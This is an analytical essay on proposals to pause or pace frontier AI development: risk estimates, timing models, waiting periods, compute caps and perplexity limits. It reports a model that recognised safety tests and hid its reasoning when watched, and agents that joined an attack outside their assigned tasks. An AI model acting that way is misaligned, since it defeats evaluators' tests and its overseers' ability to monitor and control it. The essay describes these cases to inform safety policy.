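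Geoffrey Irving thinks the most important evidence will not come in time. He was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and now holds the same post at Resolution, a research organisation. In his TIME essay of 3 October, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He thinks actions over the next two to 10 years will decide the outcome and calls for a pause now.

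He says the 50% is a rough figure, expressing his view that several basic disagreements about AI remain open. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course. The figure is weak as a measurement because someone could give it for almost any unresolved question. But his conclusion doesn't need a number that high. In the example, a 20% chance justifies acting if the year of waiting reveals nothing.

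Irving explains why he expects so little from waiting in an interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. He thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working through the transition from human-level to superhuman systems. Tom Reed adds in his account of the interview that all the existing evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. If models change significantly in that transition, further tests on weaker ones can't show whether the plans will work. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years but allows that it could take 10 to 20. Even with the extra time, researchers couldn't test a superhuman system before one existed.

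This argument also complicates the case for a pause, because if only superhuman systems can provide the decisive evidence, researchers won't get it during a pause either. Irving proposes using the time for a much broader range of theoretical and experimental alignment research. A pause is therefore worthwhile only if some of that research can show how a superhuman system will behave before anybody builds one.

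Amodei raises the same difficulty about the six-month pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. He thinks it made little sense because the models at the time were too weak to be worth studying, and asks, "what would you do with the extra time?"

Amodei's argument for waiting is good when applied to alignment experiments but weaker for laws and treaties, because officials didn't need a deceptive AI model to start designing ways to inspect data centres. Those preparations take years, and an earlier start would have been useful in 2026. His reasoning could also justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely, since next year's models will always be more informative than this year's. They will also be more dangerous, so at some point the extra knowledge stops being worth the extra risk. Amodei thinks that point has come, partly because of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident.

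### Adopting a technology gradually

Governments can also let a technology spread slowly and watch what happens. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modeled this choice mathematically. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it was clear that the models harmed learning.

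A planner who cares about the whole economy should let a sector switch when:

extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × value lost if that happens

In their illustration, there is a 20% chance that the technology will eventually cause a disaster. If it will, the disaster has a 5% chance of striking each year. The yearly chance at the start is therefore 20% × 5%, or 1%. If the disaster struck, half the sectors that had adopted the technology would be unable to switch back, and they would suffer damage worth one to five times their output.

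In the model, each year without a disaster slightly lowers the planner's estimate of the chance that one is still to come, from 20% at the start to about 17% after four years and 8% after 20. The best plan is therefore to adopt the new technology slowly. If output grows by 2% a year with the old technology and 2.6% with the new one, the last sectors should switch after about 40 years.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that if output grows by 3.8% a year with the new technology, adoption should wait almost 60 years. They give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. The damage it could do grows along with its abilities, so a disaster would be worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters little by comparison. When the possible damage is smaller than the benefits, a better technology should spread faster.

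Companies left to themselves would switch to the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. The best remedy is a tax set separately for each sector, but setting it requires detailed knowledge of the harms. A government without such knowledge could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

The estimates of 40 and 60 years depend on illustrative numbers, so the paper doesn't show that adopting AI should take that long. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not they use the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, a government should try it early in a few sectors. Faster adoption can also be best if rules can prevent misuse.

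Their model is about how a technology spreads, whereas Kaplan's decision is about developing one. But if AI research counts as a sector, it has the features that should make it one of the last to adopt AI. The possible damage is very large, most of it would fall on people outside the company, and it may be impossible to switch back. In practice, however, AI companies are among the first to use their own models.

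### The cost of delay

Acemoglu and Lensman measure the harm from delay in lost output, while the philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures it in lives lost. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could develop cures for disease and ageing. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

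He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. If it works, he supposes that everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, so that people could expect 60, the acceptable risk would drop to 33%.

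Bostrom then considers delaying while safety research reduces the risk. People should keep waiting as long as another year reduces their chance of dying from AI by more than it adds to their chance of dying from something else first. For example, the AI risk might be 20% today and fall by a quarter each year, while people face a 2.5% yearly chance of dying from other causes, which corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of 40 years.

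| Delay | Chance of living until launch | AI risk at launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 year | 97.5% | 15% | 82.9% |
| 2 years | 95.1% | 11.3% | 84.4% |
| 3 years | 92.7% | 8.4% | 84.9% |
| 4 years | 90.4% | 6.3% | 84.7% |

The best delay in this illustration is three years. In Bostrom's own results, which cover many settings, the best delay is mostly less than ten years. Very fast safety progress shortens the best delay because the risk soon becomes small. Very slow progress usually shortens it too, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

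The 2.5% annual death rate is open to question. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the people now alive. A constant 2.5% spreads the deaths of everyone now alive evenly over time, although most of them are young and will die much later. Using 0.8% instead raises the best delay in the illustration from three years to seven. The true figure is somewhere in between, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

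Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Once a company has a system capable of AGI, researchers can test that system instead of a weaker predecessor, so he expects safety to improve very quickly for weeks or months and then more slowly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. If tests can show how risky the system is, developers should decide the length of the pause as results come in, launching soon if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing.

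This plan needs a clear gap between having AGI and using it. If a company used the system for its own AI research during the pause, the system could start building its successor before the public launch. The pause would therefore have to cover use inside the company, which is the hardest part for outsiders to check.

The most important assumption in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that only people alive now count, as its subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, indicates. For someone who also cares about future generations, human extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive, while the harm from a few years' delay would be about the same as before. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile on that view. In a forum post introducing the paper, he adds that anyone choosing the best date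 overall would have to consider factors he left out.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His description fits the paper's advice to reach AGI quickly better than its advice to pause afterwards. Häggström, who is 58 and thinks AI might kill him before he reaches 65, is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom is weighing. Bostrom notes that people who are old or ill have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and healthy.

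### How a pause could be hard to reverse

Bostrom doesn't offer his calculations as policy advice, partly because a real pause could go wrong in ways the calculations leave out. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. Secret or military projects might continue the work. AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended, because chips and algorithms had kept improving in the meantime. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

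In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) develops the last worry. AI has advanced quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and wolajacy expects a pause would end their enthusiasm and be difficult to reverse. Progress would then depend mainly on the slow improvement of computer chips.

The fall in AI shares during autumn 2026 shows that investors can lose confidence quickly. But the end of the current boom would not necessarily mean that nobody ever develops superintelligence. Researchers would still know how to build today's models, and the companies already have more than a billion users. The worry that investment would collapse also partly conflicts with the fear of a sudden jump after the pause, because a collapse would leave companies with fewer new chips to make that jump.

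### Preparing without restricting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour preparation over early restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they expect AI to change society much as earlier technologies did. In slides of the same title about this work, Narayanan says the transformation will take decades. If he is right, r is small for most dangers, and people have time to learn.

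*AI as Normal Technology* calls on governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal and to rely on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. The Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary of the paper lists four kinds of resilience: protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and legal skills that defences require, taking measures that help however AI develops, and taking measures that make sense only if AI remains under human control.

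Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. For example, a government that kept advanced AI in the hands of a few companies would give them great power that it might struggle to take back.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, calls restricting access to AI brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If a dangerous model gets out anyway, the restriction has failed, whereas defences spread across society could still limit the damage. But the paper also warns that governments that don't invest heavily in resilience may later have to take harsher and less effective action. Its approach therefore has a deadline too, although the paper doesn't give a date.

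The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about speed. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its members expect a transformation within 2 to 10 years and dispute the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The evidence since then favours the project's view on the speed of AI research, but it favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view on the wider economy, where large effects have not yet appeared.

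Resilience is well suited to dealing with misuse of a finished model, because hospitals can stockpile medicines and software companies can fix flaws. It is less suited to Kaplan's decision, because stronger defences outside a laboratory don't help anyone find out whether the AI inside it is building a successor that people can't control. Governments would need inspectors and reliable tests for that.

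Some preparation makes sense under either view. *Radical Optionality* argues for building governments' capacity to oversee AI now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. In the worked example, if r is 60%, waiting leads to an average loss of 12.8, compared with 10 for acting now. If preparation adds a loss of 1 but reduces r to 20%, the average loss from waiting falls to 6.6, including the preparation, and waiting becomes the better choice. But that reduction depends on somebody acting promptly once the evidence arrives.

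## Replacing dates with conditions, waiting periods and slowdowns

To make prompt action more likely, several companies and researchers have proposed trigger conditions, which tie an agreed action to a measured capability or event rather than a calendar date. For example, a company might promise to stop training larger models once its current one can do the work of a whole research team, without having to forecast when that will happen.

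A trigger still has to allow for the lead time. If a response takes L months and the measured ability doubles every d months, the trigger must go off when the ability reaches the dangerous level divided by 2^(L/d). Suppose the dangerous level is a time horizon of 2,000 hours, or a work-year, and horizons double every 3.6 months. A company that can respond in one month could wait until horizons reached about 1,650 hours. Legislators who need 30 months would have to start when horizons reached about six hours, a level Claude Opus 4.6 had passed by March 2026. Trigger conditions therefore work best for responses that are already prepared.

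### Whether there will be one decision

Kaplan described a single choice about whether to let AI train its successors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, argues that recursive self-improvement is a broad spectrum and objects that people often treat it as all or nothing. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei puts work that AI companies have done for years at one end, such as using models to make calculations on chips more efficient or to write code that filters data. At the other end is full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks AI can't do yet but may be able to do soon, and which he thinks any company would be unwise to allow. He wants a principled way to draw a line between the two.

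Without a defined threshold, a company could move across the whole spectrum of automation in small steps. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of its research done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, Claude led about 26% of research and development tasks, up from zero in February. "Led" means that Claude completed a complex task from start to finish on a simple instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic found no case in which Claude worked fully autonomously. The company was running about 30,000 agents on research and engineering, almost six for every employee.

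Each step towards that 26% was probably sensible on its own. Claude produces code faster than people can review it, so an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. Claude also graded how much of the research it had led, and people then checked the results. None of these steps amounts to a decision to let AI build its successor, but as they add up, people could remain formally in charge of work they no longer follow.

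Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants the US government to require reports on how much of the research loop companies have automated, according to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*. Such reports would make a gradual handover visible, but they wouldn't stop it unless somebody also set a level of automation at which it had to stop.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

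Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each capability requires. All three frameworks cover automated AI research, but their 2025 versions set different thresholds for it.

OpenAI's most serious threshold was an AI equivalent to a superhuman research scientist, or one that produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI said it would halt development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's upper threshold was progress fast enough to fit two years of average 2018–2024 progress into one year. Google DeepMind's threshold was an AI that could replace any team of Google's AI researchers at a similar cost. The companies regularly revise the documents that set these thresholds.

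The same evidence could therefore trigger one framework and not another. METR estimated a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic, which is far below OpenAI's fivefold threshold but close to Anthropic's, although the estimate and the two thresholds use different baselines.

Speed is also hard for outsiders to judge, so a threshold based on it needs someone to decide whether it has been met, as well as a number. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. Even people who saw all the evidence disagreed about what it showed or were very unsure, because much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

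At present the company usually judges for itself whether the conditions have been met, and it has a reason to be lenient. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. The same piece reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. OpenAI released Astra although the testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

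When tests are inconclusive, a company may continue if the rule is to stop only when a model proves dangerous, but must stop if the rule requires it to show that the model is safe. As models get better at recognising tests, more results will be inconclusive, and the choice between these rules will matter more than the exact threshold.

### Conditions for a pause

In June 2026 Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, said they expected the company to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They left open what would trigger a pause, what would lift it and who would adjudicate. They therefore described what an agreement would need, but a company could not use their conditions to determine whether to stop on a particular day.

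The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Anthropic's proposal "cost-free" rhetoric about an option the company doesn't plan to take, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. He is right that every company can promise to pause if the others do, and then they can all carry on. Anthropic has since taken some steps without waiting for anyone else, but these are much smaller than a pause.

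### Waiting periods

Amodei proposes a waiting period, a fixed time during which a company may not use a new frontier model to develop later ones. He suggests that US law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days for any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, and that a qualified agency be able to extend this substantially.

Such a rule applies without anyone having to decide how autonomous the research has become. It gives people a fixed time to examine each generation of models before it helps build the next. Clark's calculation of how errors grow over many generations suggests they need that time. Meanwhile, the company can continue its research with the previous model.

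Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said the company might lengthen it, and that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. The rule bars research meant to make future models more capable, but exempts work on alignment, security and safety. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work falls into which category, and compares the rule to written instructions for a coding agent, which the agent can ignore.

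The objection is fair because much safety research also makes models more useful. The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" leaves another loophole. If a company improved its model every week, but never significantly in a single step, the waiting period might never start.

Even with an honest definition, somebody would need to check what runs on the company's chips. Lifland (2026) notes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any limit on its research by using computing power that nobody monitors. Outside staff with employee-like access could look for unmonitored computing, but they would need a complete list of the company's chips.

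Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security and safety were not good enough by January. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were still moving, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the delay.

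Outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they can't confirm how long the delay is, but there is some evidence that it is real. Techtrenches.dev found that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic had therefore decided to delay at least five weeks before Amodei announced it.

### Caps on computing power for research

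*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, proposes capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for this and 19% for serving customers. To meet a cap of 15%, it would have to move most of the 49-point difference to serving customers and to safety research.

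The company would log every job on its chips, including the user, the model and the chip-hours. AI models and people would then sort the jobs by whether they improved capabilities. Any job that helped both capabilities and safety would count towards the cap, which removes one way of cheating but also discourages some useful safety work. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

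On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that this basic audit isn't strong enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have much more reason to cheat during one. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported using 15%, the most the cap allows, could be using 21%, which is two-fifths over the cap.

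Cutting the share of the company's computing power used for capabilities research from 64% to 15% would immediately reduce the computing power for that research by about three-quarters. But the cap limits only the share. If the company's total computing power quadrupled every year, 15% of the new total would match the original amount after a little over a year.

A waiting period before using new models could complement a cap on AI R&D compute. In their forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and Dean judge the cap to be about equally good or slightly better. A cap slows research at once, while a waiting period has more effect later, when AI does more of the research. They would use both, or whichever one was politically possible if only one was.

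A cap on the size of individual training runs would be easier to check but less useful. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports, from Kaplan's figures, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. That is under a fifth of the estimate for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, so a cap set at the size of Grok 4's training run would not have restricted them.

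### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

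Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. This question replaces Kaplan's, and people would have to answer it again at every threshold. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) adds that Altman and Brockman don't think laboratories alone should determine the limit, and accept that applying the criteria will take some judgement. They want common standards partly because OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether its rivals were being as careful, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

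Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, used together with other tests. Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.76 gives a perplexity of about 2.1, which means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 2.1 equally likely ones. A loss of 0.70 gives a perplexity of about 2.0. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in November that companies commit not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

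Perplexity has a large advantage over most other triggers because it can be measured without knowing how much of the research AI did, so nobody has to decide where a company stands on Amodei's spectrum. Pachocki also thinks that alignment work is unlikely to keep up if AI greatly speeds up pretraining, and a limit would prevent models from getting too far ahead of that work.

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's record of losses. He considers loss an excellent research tool but gave three objections to using it as a limit, the first being that it does not measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. The table combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

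| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 was considerably more capable. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss, although their scores rose from 130 to 140.

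Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. His third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

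Anthropic's test results give his third objection some support. On an automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better, its small model Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. This suggests that models with more pretraining behave better. But Kaplan acknowledges that newer models are also better at noticing tests, which could produce the same pattern.

A shared limit would also have to account for differences in how companies split text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) points out on the forum LessWrong, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict text equally well, each with a loss of 0.99 per word. If one uses 1.3 tokens per word and the other uses 1.5, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.66, and the second is below Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70. Companies could largely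 avoid this discrepancy by measuring loss per character on the same text.

Knowing where to put the limit is harder. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of OpenAI's graph, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where." Pachocki can't predict the next levels either, so any number would be a precaution, chosen before anyone knew whether it was needed.

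Kaplan would also track how capable finished models are overall, how well they evade monitors and how much AI speeds up AI research, and would combine these measures with outside auditors and a waiting period. Pachocki already wants "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so the two disagree less than the objections suggest. Several measures would be harder for a company to manipulate than one, but somebody would have to decide what happens when the measures conflict.

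### How much time the measures would gain

The AI Futures Project has used its simulation of AI progress to estimate how long some of these measures would delay AI. Lifland reports medians for the training delay and the waiting periods, while Larsen and Dean give a rough estimate for the cap.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
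| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

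The training delay gains so little time because other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic did with the six weeks, and fixing 18,000 security issues could be worth far more than three days of delay.

The figures for the longer waiting period assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day figures assume that the rule stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress. A rule that covered only major new models, or that began after Congress had spent a year or two on it, would achieve less. All the figures for waiting periods are medians of very wide ranges.

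Requiring a wait for each new model delays full automation by roughly the length of one wait. The company keeps working with the previous model in the meantime, so under the 14-day rule its research in effect uses AI that is two weeks out of date. If it could do nothing during each wait, ten successive models would add 140 days. The waits delay white-collar automation nearly twice as long as full automation, probably because AI does more of the research by then and the company loses more by using an older model.

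An extra two months is useful to a company testing one model, but it is a small part of the 30 months that the main measures in the SAFE AI Act might take.

### Pausing first, then negotiating

Lifland and his colleagues welcome the waiting period but think the risk warrants much more. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. They would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Larsen and Dean similarly treat their one-year cap as time to arrange something more durable.

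Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He cites his long-standing worry about authoritarian states, and argues that AI's benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. This is also a condition, but he doesn't say what evidence would meet it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei's position depends on careful engineering and moderate caution being enough, which Amodei asserts more than he argues.

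People also disagree about how much of its lead the United States can safely lose. In September Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and reported in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. If no lead ever seems large enough, the condition for slowing down will never be met.

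ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without the benefits of following closely, such as training on American models' output and copying proven methods. A 60-to-90-day wait would use up only part of even the smaller lead. The year's delay from a 15% cap is longer than the smaller lead and slightly shorter than the larger one, so it would be safe only if slowing American developers also slowed Chinese developers considerably. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect Chinese developers to slow somewhat, because they would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

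A pause by the most careful companies alone could also backfire. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes demands that individual companies stop regardless of what their rivals do. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, and that in that case people will depend on AI companies that take alignment seriously. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

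Lifland's plan avoids part of this problem because it allows American companies to resume. Somebody must still decide when negotiations have failed. His test is whether the Chinese government seems determined to race, which is a judgement about another country's intentions and includes no date or measurement.

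## How researchers, commentators and the public have responded

Many of the people who want AI to slow down also build it for a living, so critics have asked what the companies gain from the warnings. Favaro and Clark published their case for a coordinated slowdown on 4 June 2026, only days after Anthropic filed confidentially for a share offering.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." He thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement.

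In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), the analyst Rob Enderle accepted that Anthropic's productivity gains were probably real, but he thought the company was publicising them to persuade investors that it led the field and needed enormous funding to manage its technology safely. Landymore complained more broadly in December 2025 that predictions of doom are a form of hype that distracts from AI's damage to the environment, the industry's disregard for copyright and the technology's addictive effects on users.

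A related charge is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to hold back its competitors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and informal adviser to President Trump, had accused Anthropic of using fear to encourage regulation that would in effect ban cheaper open-source models. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research asked whether Anthropic wanted a freeze to keep its lead in selling AI to businesses.

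Anthropic had been giving similar warnings long before June, though the timing that month looks suspicious. It told governments in October 2024 that they had eighteen months to act, and Kaplan gave his interview six months before the filing. A company that warns this often will sometimes do so just before a share sale. Amodei's September essay also came before the shares began trading in November.

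Anthropic has made small sacrifices for safety, but it hasn't shown that it would give up its lead. In April it held back Mythos Preview from public release, and in the autumn it let METR's staff inspect its work, delayed a large training run and began a waiting period for new models. The inspection gave outsiders the chance to publish unwelcome findings, which an advertising campaign wouldn't need to do. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay gained only days, and holding back a model because it is too powerful can also impress investors.

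OpenAI's behaviour is harder to explain as a way to sell shares. According to Kommersant's *Politico*, Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026, for safety reasons. However, OpenAI's revenue was well below target by November, so it may also have had a commercial reason to wait.

Whether a slowdown would protect Anthropic depends on the rule. A freeze on all new models would preserve the leader's advantage, as Mueller feared. A waiting period for each new frontier model would slow the leader first, and rivals could use the time to catch up. Sacks's charge applies better to tests before release, because a regulator might demand more proof of safety for an open model, which its developer can't recall after people have downloaded it.

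Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks Amodei is mostly honest, because Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it. Even if he weren't honest, a warning can be both profitable and true. Suspicion that the warnings are marketing is a good reason to discount claims that only the company can check, but a weaker reason to discount the attack on Hugging Face, which embarrassed OpenAI and was examined by outside investigators.

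### Whether the danger is real

Jerry Kaplan (not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan) earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he calls the public debate about AI "a real clown show". He thinks people should concentrate on near-term risks such as cybersecurity, a view close to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience.

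He accepts that AI is capable, and has argued that it may already have reached something like AGI. But he told the podcast host Yascha Mounk that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk", about as worrying as the chance that aliens will land tomorrow. He blames decades of science fiction for the fear. Films have also depicted real risks, such as nuclear war, so the influence of science fiction doesn't show that the idea is wrong, though it may explain why it spreads so easily.

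Jerry Kaplan gives a much less alarming account of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI turned off the model's safety controls, which he considers reasonable in a test of hacking skill, and then failed to build a secure test environment. He calls that failure "incompetence and negligence". He also objects to talk of a thousand agents joining forces, because they were all copies of one program, each working on its own problem.

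He is right that OpenAI's test was badly built. But METR found that many of the agents shared messages and joined an attack they knew was outside their tasks, which doesn't fit his picture of each agent working alone. If they were all one program, that could be worse, because a fault in it would appear in every copy at once. Negligence is also hardly reassuring when the negligent company is one of the two leading the field.

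Jerry Kaplan suggests that AI is an ordinary dangerous product. If so, there is no special deadline, because courts and regulators can respond after the first accidents, as they do with unsafe toys.

Other sceptics doubt the timing more than the danger. Landymore's December article cited Yann LeCun, one of the field's founding figures, among experts who don't believe the design behind today's chatbots can lead to the all-powerful systems that Anthropic's Kaplan fears. In June Mueller said nobody had shown AI improving itself in the real world, and that a shortage of computing power would hold it back. Giansiracusa thought Anthropic's figures on AI-written code showed a helpful tool rather than "a great leap".

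The evidence since June has gone mostly against skeptics of rapid AI progress. By September, AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, and in November METR found that AI had probably sped up Anthropic's progress. But there was still little evidence that AI could choose research problems well, so LeCun could still be right about this last part of the work. Mueller's point about computing power also remains a serious objection to any forecast of very rapid progress.

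### Whether the warnings go far enough

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic after three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, in a post quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He said his former colleagues' fear of a catastrophe by the end of the decade was "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private.

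Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* included his explanation of why people who believe this keep building AI. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to build advanced AI first because they expected nobody else to act responsibly. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies but less optimistic about preventing a global race. He thought preventing one might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

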